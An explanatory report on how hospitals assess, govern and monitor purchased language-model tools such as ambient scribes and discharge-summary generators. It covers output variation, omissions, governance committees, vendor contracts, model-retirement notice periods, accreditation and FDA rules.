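# How hospitals validate and monitor the language models they buy

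## What hospitals buy and who can change it

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text. It calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment (a token) is, adds one, and repeats until the text is complete. Hospitals buy software that uses these models to draft consultation notes, summarize long charts, prepare replies to patients' messages or suggest diagnoses. The hospital has to judge whether the generated text is safe to rely on before staff start using the tool, and keep judging it for as long as they use it, because the supplier can change the software after the sale.

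Model providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the models by running enormous amounts of text through them and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Training ends before a given patient arrives, so the model's information about her comes from the prompt, which is the text the software sends with each request. The prompt usually contains instructions and part of her record.

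### Variation, hallucination and omission

A language model can produce different text from the same prompt. The software normally picks each token by a weighted random draw, called sampling, and one different token can change the rest of the passage. A setting named temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to servers that process many customers' requests together. The size of the batch affects the order of the arithmetic, which slightly changes the rounding and can change which token the program picks when two are nearly tied. *The Non-Determinism Tax* (2026), an engineer's post on tianpan.co, reports 80 different outputs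 from 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. Many such differences are probably harmless rewording, but a hospital that runs a test case once sees only one of the texts the tool might produce.

Some of those texts will be wrong, and in a clinical note the errors take two main forms. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, asked ten physicians at UC San Diego to try a chart-summary tool from Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of electronic records. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as moderate, although the cardiology note recorded it as severe. Engineers call this a hallucination, but "unsupported claim" is a more exact name for a statement that the record contradicts or does not contain. The second form is omission, as when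 another summary left out that doctors were assessing a patient for a kidney transplant, although one of its source notes mentioned the assessment.

The physicians' comments mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other errors five times. These counts don't measure how common each problem was in the summaries, because ten doctors chose what to remark on and nobody checked every sentence against the chart. The tool also ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens, input and output together, so it sometimes had room for just two notes. Current models can take in far more. In a separate study of simplified CT reports for cancer patients, which Alyx Arnett describes in the trade magazine *24×7*, radiologists found clinically relevant omissions about as often as factual errors (7% of cases versus 6%).

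Omissions are harder to spot, though. Felix Busch, a co-investigator on the CT study, told Arnett that a summary that leaves out a lung nodule still reads well and gives the reader no reason to look further. But in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, GPT-4 omitted important information less often than the clinicians did.

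### The products and how many hospitals use them

The usual starting point for measuring adoption is a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI inside their record system and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The next round of the survey ran from April to October 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals now used generative AI of some kind, including tools outside the record system. The share using it inside the record system was 61%, nearly double the figure from a year earlier. Adoption also varied widely by record vendor. In 2024, 48.8% of Epic's hospitals had generative AI in their record system, compared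 with 15.6% of Oracle's.

The most common product is the ambient scribe, which 73% of hospitals use. It records and transcribes the consultation, then uses a language model to turn the transcript into a structured note, which the clinician corrects and signs. The note may omit anything that nobody says aloud. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, interviewed staff in an English pilot who had to add missing medication doses and pieces of patient history to the summaries. Not all products called ambient scribes work the same way. Moura, Mishuris and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative effectiveness of ambient documentation tools in primary care*, compared three at Mass General Brigham, one of which sent the recording to a remote human scribe and returned a draft hours later.

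Other tools work from the chart. Hospitals use AI to write discharge summaries (34% of hospitals), summarise charts for nurse handovers (33%) and write messages to patients (42%). Drafting a reply can involve more than one model. At the Dutch hospital in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted incoming messages into four categories that Epic had chosen, each with its own prompt, and GPT-4 then wrote the draft. A change to either model, or to the sorting, could alter the draft the clinician saw.

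Clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with diagnosis or treatment, stands at 54%, but the survey question also covered older predictive programs without language models. General chat tools are harder to count because the survey had no category for them. The Mayo Clinic gave hospital doctors and other clinicians ChatGPT Enterprise, outside the record system, for two months in early 2026. Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* that 11 of 20 respondents used it for clinical reasoning at the start and 5 of 17 at the end. By then, documentation and summaries were the most common use. The groups were small and the surveys anonymous, so some of the shift may be due to differences in who responded.

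Surveys of doctors suggest that clinical use of AI is growing. Over 80% of respondents to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used AI professionally, mostly for documentation and summaries. By November, more than half of the US physicians surveyed by Doximity, a network for doctors, said they used AI daily. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that this use was spreading from paperwork to clinical uses such as searching the medical literature. These surveys measure use by doctors, which may include chat tools that no hospital bought.

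### One discharge summary, from ward to model and back

A discharge summary tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen now. The facts are scattered across admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and test results, as *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* explains, and often a single clinician has to pull them together. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how one product generates these summaries at the University Medical Centre in Groningen, in the Netherlands.

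The chain starts with the hospital, whose staff write the notes. Epic, the vendor, supplies a tool called Drafted Hospital Course, which collects the patient's demographic details, problem list, coded events and certain types of note, and sorts them by date. Laboratory results and vital signs reach the model only if someone mentioned them in a note. Epic's software adds a prompt and sends everything to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI trained and Microsoft runs on its Azure cloud, so two companies share the provider's role. GPT-4o returns Dutch text for the section on the hospital stay. In routine use, a doctor must review and edit it.

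The hospital had little control over the system. Epic chose and maintained the model, and the research team could not substitute another. Epic also keeps the exact prompt secret, so the researchers could publish only a general description.

| What can change | Who can change it | Possible effect on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider releases and retires versions; the vendor chooses which one the product uses | Different wording, errors and omissions from the same notes |
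| System prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) | Vendor | A new instruction about "routine" detail changes what the model leaves out |
| Sampling settings | Vendor | More variation between runs, or a shorter maximum length |
| Retrieval (how the software selects material from the record) | Vendor | A note that the software does not fetch cannot appear in the summary |
| Safety filter (a check that blocks certain content) | Provider or cloud host | The filter could block a passage about an overdose or self-harm |
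| Interface | Vendor, with some settings left to the hospital | The doctor may find it easier or harder to check the draft against its sources |
| Local template | Hospital, often with the vendor's approval | Headings and required details appear or disappear |
| The record itself | Hospital staff | A new type of note may fall outside the vendor's list and never reach the model |

Users can't see several of these changes on the screen. Software calls a model by name, and tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) warns that a name such as "latest" can come to refer to a model with new weights, an altered system prompt or a different safety filter. Version pinning, or fixing the product to one dated version, guards against such changes, but the vendor can still change its own prompt or retrieval. Pinning can also leave a hospital with an old model. When the San Diego physicians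 tried their chart-summary tool in late summer 2024, the GPT-4 version inside it was about 17 months old. Contracts and law determine whether anyone has to tell the hospital about a change.

Clinicians in the English scribe pilot did not control their local templates. They wanted to adjust their own prompts, but their organisation refused because it had not approved what the new wording would put into patients' letters. On the integrated system, the supplier also had to validate and test each change. The delays annoyed people, and some general practice staff gave up on the tool partly for this reason. However, these checks also meant that somebody tested a new template before it reached a patient's record. A hospital can't assume that this happens with changes to the components in the table that it doesn't control.

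### Bought products and hospital platforms

Some hospitals build and run their own systems. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels runs Qwen3-235B on its own server and has built an assistant that opens inside its Epic record system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that every prompt begins with the date, the clinician's name and role, and the patient's allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations. The software then adds up to 20 documents from the hospital's files, stopping at 50,000 characters. The hospital's team chose those limits and can change them. Because the model's weights are stored on the hospital's server, no outside company can replace them. The server cost $400,000, although the paper estimates that a smaller model would run on hardware costing under $50,000. The hospital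 is also responsible for all the testing that would otherwise be expected of a vendor.

Boston Children's Hospital and Stanford Medicine Children's Health took a middle course. Each built a private chat tool on Microsoft's cloud that calls OpenAI's models. With this kind of tool, the hospital writes the prompts and decides which documents to connect, while the provider controls the weights. Both hospitals have since begun to adopt OpenAI for Healthcare, a ready-made product. It is hard to say how many hospitals have built similar tools. Among hospitals that use generative AI, 29% reported tools they had developed themselves, but Richwine and colleagues suspect that most of these hospitals adapted commercial models, for instance by writing new prompts.

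Products and platforms are also becoming harder to tell apart. Epic sells its own AI tools and also offers Agent Factory, which hospitals can use to build agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. In *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, Landi (2026) reported in October that both can now fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' software, so changes by those companies might matter too. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare now connects to Epic, according to Bruce (2026) in *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*, so the model provider is a vendor as well.

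The simplest way for a hospital to control a product it has bought is to leave it switched off. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, is holding off on 50 of Epic's AI features and plans to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*).

### Why free text is hard to score

Before language models arrived, hospitals already had experience checking software, mostly risk scores. A sepsis program, for example, estimates each patient's probability of developing sepsis, and days later the chart shows whether the patient did. If the program flagged 80 of the 100 patients who developed sepsis, its sensitivity is 80%. If a new version flags 70 of the same 100, the hospital can easily see that it catches fewer cases.

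A discharge summary has no single correct version to compare with, because two good doctors would write it differently. Automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference version, so a summary with a dangerous mistake can still score high. The AI summaries in Groningen averaged 124 words. If a summary of that length differed from its reference only in saying "moderate" instead of "severe", 123 of its 124 words would still match.

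So people have to read the summaries, which is slow and has its own problems. In Groningen, eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries, each with one by a doctor and one by the model, without knowing who or what had written them. Two clinicians read each pair and rated completeness, correctness and conciseness from one to five. They reported no hallucinations, but they did not have the full patient record and could have missed a plausible invention, so this finding deserves little weight. Most scores were also near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to detect a modest difference between two tools or two versions of one tool.

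Adding up the marks also hid a difference in completeness. The model's summaries had a lower median score than the doctors' for completeness (4.5 against 5) and a higher one for conciseness (5 against 4.5), and the median total was 14 out of 15 for both. With this scoring, a summary that loses points for leaving things out can regain them for being short. Both readers said they would trust the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. Twenty of the model's summaries scored two or less for completeness, and nine of those lacked the plan for managing the patient's condition.

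## AI governance committees

In many hospitals, an AI governance committee decides whether to adopt a language model. Names vary (council, steering committee, workgroup), so it helps to define the committee by its powers. It can approve or reject a model, set conditions on its use, require evidence about it and switch it off.

*A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Advocate Health, a large US health system, assigned the power to approve or stop AI tools. High-risk proposals go to a committee "with the authority to act", which can let the tool go ahead under the conditions set for high-risk tools, confine it to a pilot or research study, or stop it. The staff who screen requests also need the power to turn away proposals that lack proper documentation, or they end up searching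 for it themselves.

Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that IT leaders at Parkview Health and elsewhere now design a tool's off switch before launch. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that hospitals also plan how staff will work while the tool is offline. People who investigate an AI failure may need to overrule colleagues who chose the product, so *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a proposal for reviewing such failures, would keep reviewers independent of vendor relationships and let them assign corrective work to vendors.

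Purchasing staff negotiate the price and terms of new software, and a security team checks whether outsiders could get at the data. A summary tool can pass both reviews and still write "moderate" where the chart has "severe". Research ethics boards do consider harm to patients, but only in research. Advocate's framework leaves out tools that researchers are testing under an approved protocol with informed consent. Under that framework, security and financial approval come after the AI review.

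Other hospitals divide responsibilities differently. Joyce and colleagues report that at Bryan Health, a governance workgroup first decides whether a proposal needs full review. If it does, five smaller groups (clinical, IT and security, legal, quality, and data analytics) each apply their own 12-question assessment. Duke-Margolis (2024), a health policy institute at Duke University, favors separating governance from AI strategy, which it defines as choosing the kinds of tools to pursue. In practice the two overlap, because a committee with limited staff has to choose what to work on.

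### From intake to retirement

At Advocate, every tool has a "business owner", the leader responsible for deploying it. If the tool is clinical, the owner must be a clinical leader. The owner starts the process with an intake form that covers the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits, the worst that could happen and the evidence so far. The tool also needs an entry in an inventory. Some hospitals record the owner's name, the model version and known risks. Inventories can grow long, and the health system CommonSpirit tracks 260 active AI tools, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026).

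The next step is to sort tools by risk. Advocate's data scientists begin with ten screening questions, such as whether the tool could cause more than minor harm or supports diagnosis. Any worrying answer leads to an in-depth review, which ends in a rating of low, moderate or high risk. About half of the tools reviewed so far have been rated low risk. Only high-risk tools go to the committee for a decision.

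Language models used in patient care are hard to assign to a risk tier. Under Advocate's in-depth questions, any "black box" that could do more than minor harm is rated high risk, and the definition of a black box includes deep learning models too complex to understand. Recording people is also rated high risk. Read literally, the questions put an ambient scribe in the top tier for both reasons. But the same paper describes moderate-risk tools as ones that may influence documentation while a human reviews the output, which sounds a lot like a scribe. *Large language models in healthcare* (2026), a research review, proposes tiers specifically for language models and would put clinicians' draft documentation in the middle. Most of the studies it covers used benchmarks or simulations, so these tiers are reasoned proposals that nobody has yet shown to predict harm.

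Stanford Health Care's process is the best documented. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, describe an assessment for "fair, useful and reliable" models in three stages:

1. **What and why.** Staff define the problem, estimate the benefit and cost, and interview people about ethical concerns. The benefit estimate comes from a simulation that takes into account whether staff have time to act on the tool's output.
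2. **How.** They work out what the tool needs technically and name its owners: a representative of the clinical service, someone responsible for the budget and someone responsible for the software.
3. **Impact.** They plan how to measure the tool's effects, how often to check it and when to update or retire it.

A committee of hospital and medical school leaders meets monthly to decide which proposals advance. Two of the first six went ahead. The reasons given for holding others back were mostly financial, so a refusal by this committee doesn't imply that a tool was dangerous. A tool for spotting heart attacks in the emergency department would have affected only about 150 patients a year, and a plan to prevent emergency visits by cancer patients required full-time nurses.

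Not every tool gets the full assessment. When Stanford considered using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the team did only the ethics part so that the project could move to a pilot. Stanford's Responsible AI Lifecycle, a set of rules from 2023, now determines which proposals need an assessment. A proposal to transcribe Zoom meetings doesn't need one, for example, according to *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI* in Becker's Hospital Review.

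Once a tool is running, the tool's business owner at Advocate must regularly sign a statement confirming that staff still use it for its approved purpose, that the data and workflow have not changed much, that the benefits have appeared, and that no unforeseen risks or regulatory concerns have come up. If the original review identified specific risks, the owner must also say how to evaluate each one. Joyce and colleagues point out that hospitals need to reassign the owner's role when people change jobs. Even a bought product needs someone inside the hospital, often from IT, who understands the technology.

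Hospitals retire some AI tools for reasons that have little to do with safety. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) includes tools that patients ignored and tools that new Epic features made redundant.

### Membership, workload and waiting times

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, which combines recommendations from several published frameworks, calls for committees to include data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, experts in ethics and law, and patients. In practice, membership can be more corporate. Hackensack Meridian Health lists ten departments that lead its AI governance program, including finance, human resources and "network growth". The list does not include patients, although a separate group gives clinical advice. Stanford HEAL-AI's *our process* describes a standing panel of patients, outside the committee, who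 receive training in AI and discuss matters such as consent and how to weigh false alarms against missed cases.

A committee's decisions also depend on the evidence it receives. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes an 11-week pilot among nurse practitioners and similar staff, agreed between unions and a health system. An oversight committee of physician leaders, lawyers and other executives monitored the expansion. The pilot tracked the number of notes the scribe wrote, how much of each note the clinician kept, the time spent on notes and the share of appointments closed the same day. None of these measures counts errors. The share of text kept comes closest, but it includes any mistakes the clinician missed.

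The most direct figures on workload come from Elion, a company that helps hospitals assess technology and so has an interest in the subject. It surveyed health systems and interviewed leaders at more than 20 of them. Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* reports that most receive four to six new proposals a month, while half decide fewer than three. A committee that received five proposals a month and decided three would add 24 to its backlog each year. Two-thirds of the systems involved at least 15 people in governance, but more than three-quarters had no more than two full-time staff to run it.

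Funding is also limited. Advisory Board (2025) describes a survey of 182 hospital leaders in which the median hospital set aside 4.2% of its IT quality or safety budget for AI governance and safety. The figure was 6.8% at large systems and 2.3% at small hospitals.

Waiting times are harder to find, but Stanford's can be estimated. In 2024 its team had enough staff to finish one assessment a month and expected to have two under way at any time. A rule from queueing theory called Little's law gives the average time each takes:

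time per assessment = number under way ÷ number finished per month = 2 ÷ 1 = 2 months

Waiting for the monthly committee meeting could add a few more weeks. At a rate of one tool a month, assessing CommonSpirit's 260 tools would take more than 21 years. Hospitals have little choice but to approve many tools quickly, so they depend heavily on the screening.

### Three hard cases

Advocate's definition of AI is broad enough to cover a new AI feature in software the hospital already owns, even if that software has nothing to do with patients. But its process begins when an owner fills in a form, which may not happen for a feature that nobody requested. This worried people at a July 2026 summit of about 50 health executives, academics and sponsors. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that AI features were switching on inside finance and staffing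 systems and dozens of other products without going through intake.

Some committees do not review every AI tool. The UW Health committee in Wisconsin, described in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, covers AI that affects clinical care but not purely financial models. A new summary feature in the record system should require a new decision at both UW Health and Memorial Health, provided someone tells the committee about it. Memorial Health could hold off on 50 Epic features because it knew about them and could leave them switched off. Joyce and colleagues recommend asking vendors to disclose updates, especially those that add AI to an existing product.

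An assessment that begins with a defined use does not fit a general chat tool that staff start using for clinical work, because they can ask it anything. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford handled ChatEHR, its own chat window inside the record system. About 150 people tried it in a pilot. An automated check of 447 summaries from July 2025 found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary. In August, executives reviewed the pilot's findings and approved a wider rollout to doctors and other senior clinicians, who had to watch a training video first.

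In effect, the executives approved a group of users and a plan for monitoring them. A later analysis of the logs grouped the users' requests into 849 kinds of medical task, far too many to approve one by one. A new clinical use of ChatEHR therefore shows up in monitoring but does not automatically need a new decision. At Advocate, a new use would conflict with the owner's statement that staff still use the tool for its approved purpose, but the owner would first have to learn of that use. Joyce and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the team responsible for a general tool defines a range of uses and tests the tool's safety across that range.

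None of this covers tools that staff find for themselves. At the July summit, most people said their organisation had an approved AI tool, but almost everyone admitted that they preferred a different one in private and would be tempted to use it at work. Nasim Eftekhari, chief AI and analytics officer at the cancer centre City of Hope, said its doctors love OpenEvidence, a free outside product, and that telling people to stop works only when the official alternative is at least as good. The hospital wants its own platform to replace 80 to 90% of this one-off use. More specific rules might also help. In *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026), the security chief of the health data company Surescripts describes telling employees which models they may use, for which purposes and in which settings.

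**A new model inside an approved product.** If Epic replaced the model behind a discharge summary tool and changed nothing else, the tool's owner at Advocate could still sign the regular statement in good faith, because the purpose, data and workflow would be the same and the statement doesn't mention the model. An owner who had noticed new errors would have to report them as an unforeseen risk, but by then the new model would already be in use.

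Joyce and colleagues come closer to treating the swap as a new decision. They want a named person to manage version updates and vendors to highlight changes that could affect safety, but write only that changes "may necessitate" another review. Stanford has a firmer rule for its automations, which are fixed tasks such as checking whether a patient is eligible for a transfer. Whenever a provider updates or withdraws a model, the team reruns each affected automation on a stored set of cases with agreed answers, and uses the results to decide what to do. Shah and colleagues don't describe sending those results back to the executives for approval. The chat window is harder to retest this way because no fixed set of cases can cover everything people ask.

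### Before and after launch

People at the July summit repeatedly made one complaint, which Digital Health Insights summed up as "Governance to launch is solved; governance to maintain is not". One leader described software that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list. It worked, but the business case had left out the permanent costs of training and oversight. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, said that nearly every product would soon contain an AI model that changes on the vendor's schedule, and that no health system could monitor them all.

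These are opinions from one meeting, and the slogan's claim that launch is solved seems too generous when committees have growing backlogs. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), which reports on a survey of more than two dozen health system leaders, also found significant gaps in validation and in places to test new tools.

Some hospitals say they keep overseeing AI tools once they are in use. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, says every proposal goes through a process that includes checks after launch on whether the software runs properly, how well the model performs and what effect it has. In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), he adds that senior executives sit on the committees and don't just receive reports. Hackensack Meridian also says its oversight continues after implementation.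 Duke Health includes AI in its ordinary safety reporting, so an AI reviewer and the tool's owners help investigate any incident that staff flag.

After Stanford launched ChatEHR, its team checked summaries from a 10% sample of sessions and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims in each, close to the figure from the pilot. This is good evidence that a hospital can monitor a tool for at least its first few months. But Stanford built ChatEHR, keeps its logs and chooses its models, and the team that assesses AI proposals also builds AI tools. A hospital that buys a finished product may have none of those advantages. More than 60% of the leaders in Elion's survey said they lacked the resources to govern AI properly, particularly for local validation and ongoing monitoring.

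## What contracts, accreditation and law require

A hospital that buys a finished product needs the vendor's cooperation to keep checking it, and can't count on that cooperation unless a contract, an accreditor or the law requires it. For ordinary AI scribes and summary tools, the contract matters most, because the accreditors' AI programs are voluntary and much of the law covers only software that counts as a medical device.

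### What a contract can secure

One detailed public template is the *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide*, published in April 2026 by the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US healthcare organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector. Staff from hospitals, insurers and device makers helped to write it, so it reflects the views of both buyers and sellers. Its 17 sample clauses are optional and show what a hospital could ask for. The guide also lists one-sided vendor terms among the sector's problems, so most hospitals may get much less than this.

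The sample contract requires the vendor to give the hospital at least 30 days' notice of updates, with release notes that list every change to the AI model. The vendor must first install the update in the hospital's test environment, and the hospital may delay or reject it if it fails the agreed checks. The guide advises hospitals to require their own approval before any update that modifies "AI model architecture", but its sample wording includes only the right to object.

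"Architecture" is also a poor trigger because it normally means the design of the neural network, and a provider can retrain a model and change its behavior without changing that design. Providers also often keep the design secret. A hospital would be safer with a clause that covers any change to the model version, system prompt, retrieval or sampling settings.

None of the sample clauses mentions version pinning. The right to delay an update lets a hospital keep its current version temporarily, but a pinning clause would name the dated version, forbid the vendor to change it without the hospital's consent, and set out what happens when the provider retires it.

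Under the template, if an update causes "system instability or performance degradation", the vendor must help the hospital return to the previous version. A crash is easy to prove, but to show that summaries have got worse, the hospital needs a measure that both sides accepted beforehand. The template has the vendor guarantee accuracy of at least "[X%]" and leaves the parties to fill in the figure and the method of measuring it. They could use sensitivity for a sepsis score, but for a discharge summary they would have to agree which omissions count, on which cases, and who reads the results. A hospital that leaves these terms blank will struggle to use its right to return to the previous version.

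The audit clause lets the hospital inspect the vendor's facilities, systems, security controls and data handling on 30 days' notice. That would help after a data breach, but finding out why a tool omits kidney transplant assessments would require other records, such as the prompts, the stored outputs and the vendor's test results. A separate documentation clause entitles the hospital to the test results, a version history and a change log. Neither clause lets the hospital audit the model provider, whose contract is with the vendor.

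The vendor must report critical incidents within two hours and all others within 24 hours. The clause covers "AI model failures" and "performance anomalies" as well as security breaches, and the vendor must supply logs and look for the root cause. It is unclear whether the clause covers errors discovered at another hospital. It should cover them, because hospitals that use the same model and prompt will probably get the same mistakes.

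After a serious incident, the hospital may keep the affected system isolated until it is satisfied that the risk is under control. This clause seems to be written for cyberattacks, since the vendor must provide evidence of security patches and, in some cases, an outside penetration test before the hospital reconnects the system. A hospital worried about bad summaries would want a simpler right to switch the tool off on suspicion, before anyone has classified an incident.

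The liability clauses also have a gap. The guide warns against capping a vendor's liability too low for patient harm caused by AI, but its sample cap makes exceptions only for data breaches, intellectual property, gross negligence and privacy violations. Another clause makes the vendor cover claims that arise from AI-generated outputs, "subject to Customer's proper use". If proper use means that a clinician checks every draft, the vendor can argue that the hospital is responsible for a missed error. The American Medical Association wants doctors, developers and healthcare organisations each to be held responsible for their own part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*), but its position is not legally binding.

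### How notice reaches the hospital

The council says in its guide that vendors should tell customers about their own changes and those made by the model's owner. But a vendor can report the owner's changes only if it is told about them, and that notice may have to come through a cloud host first.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster. Anthropic promises at least 60 days in *Model deprecations*. In May 2026, Microsoft's policy in *Model retirements* was also to give at least 60 days' notice for the models it hosts, including OpenAI's. However, Microsoft sets the retirement date when a model launches, normally 18 months ahead.

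| Company | Minimum notice | Who receives it | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months; three for specialised variants; as little as two weeks for previews | Customers actively using the model | GPT-4o: notice on 14 October 2026, shutdown on 14 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Direct customers by email; customers on cloud platforms should check the dates themselves | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retirement on 30 November |
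| Microsoft | 60 days; 30 for previews | Owners of subscriptions that use the model | Two versions of GPT-4o: replaced by GPT-5.1 on 31 March 2026 |

OpenAI gave three months' notice before shutting down GPT-4o, half the six months it promises in its policy for generally available models. It gave no reason on its page, and a user on its community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". Retirement dates also differ between hosts. OpenAI is keeping the November 2024 version of GPT-4o until January 2027, but in May Microsoft listed its retirement for 1 October 2026. The summary tool in Groningen used GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft's date is the relevant one for a product like that.

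Suppose the provider gives 60 days' notice and the contract entitles the hospital to 30:

time for the vendor to choose, adapt and test a replacement = 60 − 30 = 30 days

The hospital then has 30 days for its own tests. A full assessment at Stanford takes about two months, by the estimate in the previous section, so a similar review would finish about a month after the old model had gone. The hospital can avoid some of this rush by asking the vendor, at purchase, which dated model the product uses, and then looking up when that model may be retired. Anthropic, for example, publishes the earliest retirement date for each of its active models, which for Claude Opus 5.5 is 22 September 2027.

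Pinning therefore delays a model change only for a limited time. Anthropic has retired most of its models about a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. Microsoft grants no extensions. On its standard deployments, a vendor can choose to upgrade when a new default version appears, to upgrade only when the old version expires, or never to upgrade automatically. If a vendor picks the last option and does nothing, its product stops working on the retirement date. When Microsoft moved GPT-4o users to GPT-5.1, the new model had not previously been available on that type of deployment, so vendors who wanted to test it first had to use another type. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep an old model running, which is probably an option only for large vendors.

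Some model changes involve no retirement. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" at a newer model, and its *Changelog* (2026) says the company will keep updating the model behind that name. OpenAI recommends other models for production use, and no notice period would apply to a product that used "chat-latest" anyway.

A forced move to a new model can also remove a setting the vendor relies on. Newer Claude models accept only the default temperature, and the October 2026 version of Anthropic's interface removes the setting. A vendor that had set the temperature to zero to reduce variation between drafts would lose that control when the old model was retired. The hospital would need to know about the lost setting as well as the new model's name.

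### Accreditation

The Joint Commission inspects and accredits more than 23,000 US healthcare organisations and programs. Medicare accepts its ordinary hospital accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal conditions. The commission's work on AI is separate and does not count as such evidence.

That work began with guidance that the commission wrote with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of nearly 3,000 organisations that includes health systems, patient groups and technology companies. The September 2025 announcement describes high-level recommendations on policies, local validation and monitoring, which each organisation should interpret "flexibly" and fit into its own processes (CHAI, 2025). In 2026, CHAI followed with playbooks on eight subjects, including the management of third parties such as vendors. More than 100 healthcare organisations helped develop the playbooks.

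The Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that show they have suitable governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and staff training. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* states that the program "does not validate or certify individual AI products or tools". The certificate is therefore evidence about the hospital's processes. A certified hospital may still be using a poor AI scribe, and the scribe's vendor has no obligations to the Joint Commission.

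URAC, another US accreditor, has a voluntary AI program that accredits both organisations that develop AI and those that use it. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes going through the process and presents it as a check on AI governance. Accrediting developers could give a hospital some independent evidence of how a vendor manages changes, but little evidence of whether next month's version will write accurate summaries.

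### Which tools the FDA regulates

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's current guidance on what the exclusion covers is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version in January, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

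To stay outside device regulation, software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as the patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not dictate it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently.

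Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* gives a rule of thumb for whether software is a device. It probably is if it interprets images, gives time-critical orders or doesn't show its reasoning, and probably isn't if it offers options and explains them. The FDA will also ease enforcement of the device rules for some tools that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Tools that directly advise patients or caregivers generally remain devices, according to the CITI Program, which trains research staff.

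The last of the four conditions is hard to apply to language models. A tool that suggests a diagnosis can show the notes and guidelines it drew on, and a doctor can check those, but nobody can follow the billions of calculations that produced the suggestion. The FDA seems to accept this, since the Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) reports that the test depends on what the output does and whether a clinician can assess its basis, whatever kind of model produced it.

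The regulatory status of scribes and summary tools is not fully settled. The council's guide lists ambient listening products as "non-FDA regulated". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA has treated some functions that help with clinical documentation as administrative support, but that its view of the full range of documentation tools remains unclear. A tool that turns a conversation into a note looks administrative, but one that adds a likely diagnosis to the note looks more like decision support and would have to meet the four conditions.

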